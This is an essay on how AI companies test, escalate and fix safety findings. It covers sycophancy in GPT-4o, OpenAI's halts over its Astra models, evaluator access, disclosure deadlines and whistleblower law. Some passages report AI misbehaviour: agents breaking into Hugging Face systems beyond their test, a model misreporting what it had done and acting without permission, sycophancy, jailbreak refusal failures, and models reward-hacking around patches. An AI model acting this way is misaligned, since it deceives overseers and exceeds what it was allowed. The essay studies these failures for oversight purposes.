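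The favourable A/B test results were also poor evidence against sycophancy, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both in training and as one of the measures in the tests. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it will probably do well with other raters too, whether or not it has become more useful, so sycophancy would have improved the results.

A manager can still have good reason to discount a tester's impression. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the flawed updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only about a 17 per cent chance of being flawed, so a manager who launches anyway will usually release a sound update. But waiting is the better choice if a flawed release does ten times as much damage as a week's delay and a week is enough to find the flaw.

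When a tester is uneasy about a product, the company should therefore delay the release long enough to run a better test. In the GPT-4o case, testers could have written 100 messages in the voice of users who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash. Judges who did not know which version was which could then have compared the old model's answers with the new one's. This might have taken a few days, and it would have given the manager a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

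### OpenAI's halts over Astra

In 2026 OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times over a family of models called Astra. The trouble began earlier, when OpenAI agents that did not use Astra broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Grounds it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 August | Paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
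| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Internal evaluations and expert assessments |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | Tests of its safeguards |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models | It wanted additional safeguards after agents had exceeded their instructions |
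| 28 September | Announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns from internal tests |

The August halt relied on a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It was therefore enough that nobody could show Astra was below the threshold, and the evaluators did not have to prove it was dangerous.

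OpenAI did not say which person or committee decided whether the product could ship. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have recommended safeguards and management should have approved them, but the announcement mentions neither. It is unclear which staff ran the evaluations. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report that it dismantled its Preparedness team and says the team remains.

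OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a clearer power to stop work during training. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, and they don't need to persuade a product manager first. The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses to run the models.

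The threshold delayed the release by weeks at most. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

The evidence for the safeguards was substantial. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to deal with those. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" reduced risk, and OpenAI, which wanted to launch the model, decided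 whether these protections were enough.

The September halt was different because the product never shipped. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing and that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

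In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) described the decision as a delay. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the reasons. That shows whose evidence counted, but none of the three reports identifies who made the decision.

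OpenAI kept its promise from the GPT-4o case, since deception had now blocked a launch. However, GPT-6.1 Astra had also done poorly on alignment tests, so OpenAI's researchers had numbers to support their impressions. The case does not show whether impressions alone could stop a launch.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. The timing supports his request, because OpenAI announced the halt the day before AI executives met President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure over safety. The researchers' concerns could be genuine and the announcement still politically useful, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

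### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

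Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had paused model launches and would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment and a first step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who attributes the delay to "we" and names no person or committee. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and it waited because it did not yet meet that standard. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay, and he cited no test result, so this was not a case of a red-teamer's finding stopping a project.

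Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed a model, which shows that a company can stop without a rule requiring it. But its leaders also choose how long a voluntary delay lasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive argues that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

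Amodei considers the six-week training delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both views can be right, because a company can lose six weeks to its competitors while the field loses only days. The competitors keep working, and other research can continue while one training run waits.

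The estimate also gives little information about the delay's main purpose. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to keep thieves from copying its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic succeeds, the model will be safer even if it arrives almost on schedule. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing which improvements its staff completed during those weeks.

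### Should safety staff have a veto?

A common objection to letting safety staff veto a release is that they will do so too often if they are blamed for harmful releases but not for needless delays. AI companies offer little evidence either way, because their published procedures mostly give release decisions to executives and boards. Staff could also use a veto too rarely. A red-teamer whose only power is to block an entire launch may reserve it for catastrophic flaws and let several moderate ones through.

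A smaller power would reduce both risks. Testers could hold a launch for, say, three working days without anyone else's approval. After that, an executive would have to extend the hold or overrule it in writing. The company should later review what each hold achieved, counting needless delays as well as flaws found, so that testers have a reason to be accurate.

Product teams may try to avoid a required review by describing a launch as a minor update, splitting it into pieces too small to need a review, or releasing it as an unfinished trial version. OpenAI did not actively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, but it later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. OpenAI misjudged the update, but a team under pressure could understate a change on purpose. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide which changes need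 a review.

Requiring safety approval only at public release misses earlier problems. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections. A company that lets thousands of employees use a powerful model before launch needs to require approval for that internal use too.

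Product teams have more reason to hide things from someone who can stop their launch than from an adviser. Better definitions can't remove this drawback of a veto, so finders who hold one need direct access to test systems and release calendars even more than advisers do.

Giving a red team the power to block a launch can also shift blame onto it. Once the red team has approved a product, the head of the product may treat any later harm as the red team's mistake and take less care. The red team can guard against this by approving only what it tested, for example "no dangerous doses in 3,000 answers about babies". The head of the product should still sign the decision to launch, so that the red team is responsible for its tests and the head of the product for the launch.

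Supporters of a veto reply that organisations disregard advice when they have a deadline to meet. One applied scientist in Ahlawat's study learned that no finding would change a launch three months away, and OpenAI overruled its testers' impressions in April 2025. After the loss of *Columbia*, the investigators wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme for the same reason.

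These cases are good evidence that organisations ignore warnings under pressure, but weaker evidence that a veto would have changed the outcome. The testers of GPT-4o had not recognised the sycophancy, so they might well have allowed the update even with the power to stop it.

For most flaws, a short hold that can be overridden in writing seems the best compromise, since it forces someone to consider the finding but can't stop a product indefinitely. If a flaw could cause harm that no later fix can undo, the company should require a signature from someone outside the product's management before the product ships. In these cases, some needless delays are worth accepting, and an unfinished test should count as a reason to wait.

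### Testing before the gate

How much power staff need when they find a flaw depends partly on when they test, and most of the red-teamers in the Ren study started late. Suppose that training a chatbot takes 12 weeks and that a badly chosen reward makes it dishonest. If testers notice in week 3, the developers can change the reward and lose three weeks of training. If testers notice in week 12, the developers lose 12 weeks, and the company may already have promised the product to customers.

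The decision also moves up the hierarchy as a project goes on. The lead developer can probably approve the change in week 3, but by week 12 it may take the chief executive, who has to weigh the finding against the launch date and next quarter's sales. A junior red-teamer has a much better chance of persuading the lead developer than the chief executive. Anthropic's delay came even earlier, before pretraining began, when nobody had a finished model to defend.

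Testers have to examine the exact version that will ship, even if earlier tests went well. OpenAI's developers had separately tested many of the changes in the GPT-4o update, and each had looked beneficial, but the company thinks the combination may have made the model sycophantic. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks but less honest than the model before it. If developers continue training a model after it passes a test, that pass should no longer count.

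Starting early also lets both sides agree on what would block the launch before they know the result, much as Google's teams do with error budgets. For example, the rule might be that a model may not ship if it is more deceptive than the current one. A manager who first hears of this rule in week 12, along with a bad score, has good reason to dispute the test. Testers can also repeat the same measurement every week until then, so developers see a problem growing while they can still change the training.

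## Taking a finding above the product team or outside the company

Even when testers start early and both sides have agreed on what would block a launch, a product manager may decide to launch despite a finding. The finder can accept that or *escalate*, which means taking the dispute to someone with more authority. Those listed further down this table usually care less about the launch date, but going to them puts the finder's job at greater risk.

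| Route | What the finder can expect | What the finder risks | What the company may fairly keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer outside the product team | A second technical opinion within days, but no order to fix the flaw | A strained relationship with the product team | Very little, apart from customers' personal data |
| Executive | A decision, and perhaps time or money | A reputation for being difficult | Legal advice and unannounced deals |
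| Board committee | Questions to the chief executive, often after weeks | Resentment from the managers the finder bypassed | From the committee, nothing relevant; from the finder, its deliberations |
| Outside evaluator | An independent opinion, which the evaluator may publish | Dismissal, if the conversation breaks confidentiality rules | Customer data, trade secrets, and details that would help attackers |
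| Regulator | Perhaps an investigation, and an order if a law applies; often no news for months | Retaliation, for which a court may compensate the finder years later | Nothing the regulator has a legal right to see, though the company can ask it not to publish secrets |
| The public | Attention, and sometimes a very quick response | Dismissal, a lawsuit, and helping attackers | The same as for an evaluator |

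A company has good reason to keep secret a working attack on an unfixed flaw, or a training method that competitors would copy, but embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers, the company can publish that rate without revealing anything useful to attackers.

### Inside the company

A senior engineer from another team can settle a dispute about facts, such as whether an attacker would need an administrator's password. If the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether to delay a launch, the engineer has no more authority than the person who found the flaw, so an executive has to decide.

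An executive can decide more easily if the finder asks for something specific, such as "Delay the launch by five days so that we can run 3,000 more trials." The executive then knows how long the delay would be, and doesn't have to work out what to do about a general warning that "this product isn't safe." The finder should also attach the product team's reasons in the team's own words. A company can make escalation less personal by setting time limits in advance. For example, if the product team hasn't answered a serious finding within five working days, the ticket goes to the executive automatically, and nobody has to accuse a colleague of ignoring it.

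Executives may hear a safety warning and still put the launch date first. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which relies on New York Times reporting for this exchange. In late October OpenAI said that when staff replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the two employees, although an attack is easier to catch when the people building the monitor already know what happened.

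A board committee can overrule the executives, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can by delaying a release. But committee members are part-time and get most of their information from management, so staff need a way to reach the committee without their manager's permission, and a right to a written answer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly meets this need by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of serious danger. Developers must update the person who made the report every month and brief their officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

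### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they addressed as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

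Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still spot bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang co-led the programme that prepared safety cases.

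In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. By their account, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, kept his managers informed and coordinated the work with board members and top executives. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site.

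OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. But Korbak says the company told him in person, though never in writing, that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR.

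Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and said it did so because of how they handled information. They disagree about whether the three broke a rule and whether that was the real reason. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and saw that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research at the time, used disappearing messages. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside. Disappearing messages don't prove a leak, but they remove the record that could have cleared the researchers, so they are a bad choice for anyone whose employer may later question a conversation.

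Both accounts could be partly true. Staff can break a written rule while doing what their colleagues and managers treat as normal, especially during an emergency. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but it could still publish the rule, with examples of what staff may tell an outside evaluator. The researchers similarly urged the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

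They warned in their letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a grievance, and nobody has published a measurement of this effect. The warning is still plausible, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same.

The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October and set a deadline of 13 November for answers. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked for a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss staff who share safety information. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which it named on 16 November as one of four organisations that would work inside the company. However,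 the terms of that work lend some support to the fear that OpenAI would restrict outside evaluators.

### Terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The resulting terms differ a great deal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The team has six members, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

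OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject and conditions.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Selected models, data and records for an agreed subject |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
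| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR may criticise them publicly | Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
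| Delay | METR's first assessment appeared three weeks after the announcement | A period before publication in which OpenAI can respond |
| Power to require a fix | None in the published terms | None in the published terms |

OpenAI had asked for time before publication in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists time to fix findings as the first of the company's principles for evaluators. Allowing that time is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's own tests are poor, because publishing that would help few attackers and might get the company to fix the tests sooner.

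OpenAI's limits on conversations between employees and evaluators matter most to a worried employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so publicly. Apollo can therefore use an employee's tip to decide where to look, but can't base a conclusion on the tip alone. An employee who is afraid of the company can hardly use this route, because evaluators approached by an employee without approval must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

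Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, equipment and workspace, and it will report which requests for more access OpenAI turned down.

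Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

Under Anthropic's more generous terms, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another part of Anthropic's work under old terms that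 let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Better access lets an evaluator reach firmer conclusions, but those conclusions often rest on more evidence that readers can't see.

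Legislators have not been able to see the redacted material either. The chair of the British House of Commons' business and science committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). A company could ease this problem by letting a second evaluator, with no ties to the first, check the hidden evidence under the same confidentiality rules.

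An outside evaluator can contradict a company in public without losing a job there. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though Anthropic decides how to respond.

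At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over its access or redactions to the committee. The report could therefore lead to a fix, but only if the committee chooses to act. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has less public independence. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may still get more flaws fixed than the others, because its findings go straight to people who can change the training.

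### A deadline the vendor does not control

Outside researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can put stronger pressure on the vendor. In *coordinated disclosure*, they report the flaw privately and name a date on which they will publish it. The vendor can ask for more time, but the researchers decide whether to grant it. If the vendor does nothing, it will have to explain to its customers why they are exposed to a flaw that attackers can now read about.

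Researchers who report a flaw to a vendor usually give it 90 days to release a patch before they publish the flaw. This is largely because of Project Zero, a team at Google that has looked for flaws in Google's and other companies' products since 2014. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that is nearly finished can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw. Companies that build the affected software into their own products then know that a patch should be coming.

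Employees normally can't use this method against their own company because their contracts require them to keep its secrets. A company can create a milder version by agreeing that any serious finding still open after 90 days goes to the board committee, with the names of the people who postponed the fix.

The method also works less well for model flaws. A developer may be unable to remove a jailbreak completely, even with far more than 90 days, and publishing the exact prompt would help people misuse the model. The finder could instead publish the kind of harm and how often the attack worked, and give the prompt only to the developer and other testers.

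### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

The best-known test is by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to track how long vendors took to release patches. Some flaws became public before a patch existed, while others stayed secret. The researchers estimated the chance that a vendor would release a patch on a given day if it had not yet done so, adjusting for factors such as the flaw's severity.

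Disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For instance, a vendor with a 1 per cent chance of releasing the patch each day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having released it. At 2.5 per cent, it would take about 27 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

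Disclosure was not random. A flaw that is easy to understand may be both more likely to leak and easier to fix, which would make disclosure look more effective than it is. The data are from the early 2000s, when many vendors had no security team. The estimate also measures what vendors did after a flaw became public, whereas a deadline is meant to make them act before then.

Project Zero's records are newer and bear more directly on deadlines. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them, or 93 per cent. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Vendors can clearly meet such deadlines, but Project Zero mostly reports to large companies with paid security staff. It also has no comparable group of flaws without a deadline, so some of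 the improvement may have other causes.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. Maintainers who receive a report in late December will have two or three times as long as those who receive one in early January. If the reports are otherwise similar, comparing how quickly the two groups release patches, and how often those patches break something, would show the effect of a shorter deadline.

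### Fixed deadlines and the flood of reports

A deadline that is fair for one report can be impossible to meet for 45. Suppose a volunteer who can fix ten flaws a month receives 45 reports on the same day, each due to be published in 45 days. By then the volunteer will have fixed 15, and the other 30 flaws will become public without a patch. The threat of publication can't make the volunteer work faster, and it may lead to rushed patches that break other things. Project Glasswing has shown how quickly AI can produce this many reports.

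Yet AI also gives maintainers less time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it once did. In an open-source project, the fix can be such a clue, because anyone can read the changed code before most users have installed the new version. An attacker with a similar model may also find the flaw without any clue. In either case, a long disclosure deadline mainly keeps users uninformed.

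Anthropic's new policy tries to address both problems. It shortens the deadlines, but the company won't send a project many findings without first trying to agree on a pace that the maintainers can sustain. The company may also give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, it aims to involve an outside coordinator. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, regardless of any agreed pace.

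This is better than a deadline alone, but the deadline period doesn't begin while Anthropic is still holding a finding. A maintainer who asks for five reports a month may be exposed for longer than one who accepts all of them and misses some deadlines. Anthropic could reduce the danger by telling each project how many findings it is holding and how severe it thinks they are.

Short, firm deadlines make sense for companies that sell software and can hire people to fix it. When volunteers maintain the software, the finder should offer a tested patch or paid help along with the deadline. If no patch will be ready in time, the finder and the maintainer can at least publish a way for users to protect themselves, such as switching off the affected feature.

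### Whistleblower protection

Employees who report a danger to the authorities have some legal protection, but it varies with where they work, what they report and to whom.

| Law | Whom it protects | Protected reports | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models | Reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside with power to act | Contractors, most other employees, and ordinary product flaws |
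| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, volunteers and suppliers' staff | Reports of a breach to the company or an authority, and in some cases to the public | Dangers that break no law the directive covers |
| US securities laws | Staff of listed companies and their contractors; people elsewhere who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Reports of securities violations, such as misleading investors | Dangers that investors were not misled about |
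| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone, including contractors | Trade secrets given in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation | Protection against dismissal |

California's law defines *catastrophic risk* narrowly. It means, roughly, that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human control. The law would probably not cover a tester who reports that a chatbot gives parents dangerous doses for babies. An older California law protects employees of any company who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their managers, but an unsafe product may be legal.

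The Act also does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report. A safety researcher at OpenAI who tells METR about a danger can't count on the protection that would cover the same report to the attorney general. METR staff are much more likely than a state lawyer to understand the evidence, though it makes sense to limit how widely people can share secrets. Legislators could add to the list evaluators whom the company has already given access under a confidentiality agreement.

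The European rules cover many more people. They can also protect someone who goes public if the company and the authorities have taken no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But a researcher at an American company in San Francisco probably can't use them to get a job back. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, which the evaluators can't do.

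The United States appears to have no federal whistleblower law specific to AI safety, so staff have to fit their concerns into laws written for other purposes. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. Contractors especially need protection because a company can usually end their contracts without giving a reason. The bill would also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law.

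Even good laws mostly provide a remedy after the fact. A dismissed researcher may win compensation after years in court, when the product has long been on sale. Employees who plan to report a flaw outside the company should get legal advice, report it in a form the law protects, and keep a dated record of their internal warnings. Copying confidential files to a personal device can give the company a separate, valid ground for dismissal.

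### Going to the press

Some employees avoid these risks by talking to journalists anonymously. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing anonymous sources, that employees of AI companies were afraid of models the companies had not yet released. Anonymity protects the employees, but readers can't tell how many share the fear, or whether they had tested the models or only heard about them from colleagues. Companies can't respond to such a report in detail, and regulators don't know whom to interview.

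Even an anonymous report can give lawmakers and evaluators a reason to ask for the test results. It is more useful if it names the worrying test and the company's upcoming decision, because outsiders can then request a particular document. An employee who goes public about a flaw in a product already in use should describe the harm and how users can avoid it, but leave out the steps of the attack. Going public is easiest to justify when the company has refused to act, the authorities have failed to answer or have no power, and users could protect themselves if they knew.

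## Checking the fix and judging the arrangement

Pressure from a board, a regulator or a newspaper can make a company release a fix quickly, but someone still has to check whether it works. A developer may block only one of several ways to trigger the flaw, or close the ticket before any user has the new version.

### Repeating the attack

Suppose a payroll website lets any employee read a colleague's payslip by changing a number in the page's address. The developer adds a check to that page and reports the flaw as fixed. The finder then has six things to do:

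1. Run the original attack on the old version, to make sure the test itself still works.
2. Run it on the exact version that users will get.
3. Try variants, such as opening the payslip in the mobile app or requesting a whole year's payslips at once.
4. Check that employees can still open their own payslips.
5. Add the attack to the automatic tests that run before every release.
6. Confirm that users have the new version.

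Testing the variants often reveals the most, because the developer may have repaired only the page named in the report. If the mobile app fetches payslips through different code, the flaw is still there. The fourth step, checking that the fix doesn't introduce new problems, is easy to skip, but Majumdar and colleagues also call for it.

The last step is harder for some products than for others. A company that runs its own website can give everyone the fix by updating its servers. If customers install the program themselves, months can pass between developers finishing the fix, the company releasing it, and nearly all customers installing it, so the ticket should show all three dates.

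The team that made the fix shouldn't close the ticket on its own. Developers test a fix against their own explanation of the flaw, so if the explanation is wrong, the test probably is too. They may also be under deadline pressure until the ticket closes.

Finders aren't neutral either, and some will want to keep a favourite finding open. Others will have left the company or run out of time. A workable rule is that the developer proposes closing the ticket and someone outside the product team decides. If an outside researcher doesn't reply within ten working days, quality assurance staff can repeat the attack. The checker needs some protection, since a red-teamer whose boss hints that the defenders should win can also be pressed to pass a bad fix.

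If each check takes two hours, 120 fixes will take one person about six weeks. A company that can't spare the time could fully check every serious fix and a random sample of the minor ones, and rely on a code review and an automatic test for the rest.

### Why AI models need several rounds of repair

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from testing Microsoft's AI products, the last of which is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". A fix for an AI model usually lowers the failure rate, but not to zero, and may work for some prompts and not others.

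In an invented example, customers can talk a shop's chatbot into promising refunds that the shop doesn't owe. Testers try three sets of 100 prompts on the original chatbot, the same chatbot with a filter, and a retrained model without the filter.

| Result per 100 prompts | Original | With a filter | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the ticket that work | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Newly worded attacks that work | 58 | 41 | 6 |
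| Honest refund questions that the chatbot refuses | 1 | 4 | 15 |

Someone who repeated only the attacks from the ticket would choose the filter, but tests with new wordings show that it recognises the old phrases and misses most other ways of asking. Retraining works much better, but the retrained chatbot turns away 15 in every 100 honest customers and is still open to fraud. If each attack has a 6 per cent chance of working, a fraudster who tries 20 has about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

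The developers therefore have to repair the product again, and the testers need new attacks to check the repairs, because the developers have now seen these. Another of Microsoft's lessons is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tests. A fixed set shows whether an old flaw has returned, but people have to keep inventing attacks to find new flaws.

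Researchers have seldom followed a single repair for months to see how long it lasts, but several studies from 2026 measured parts of the problem. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained models in simulations whose rules had loopholes, and kept adding patches to close them. In the simulations of pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the models adapted to the wording of the patches and kept using the same underlying loophole. These patches changed rules rather than products, but a filter that targets particular phrases has a similar weakness.

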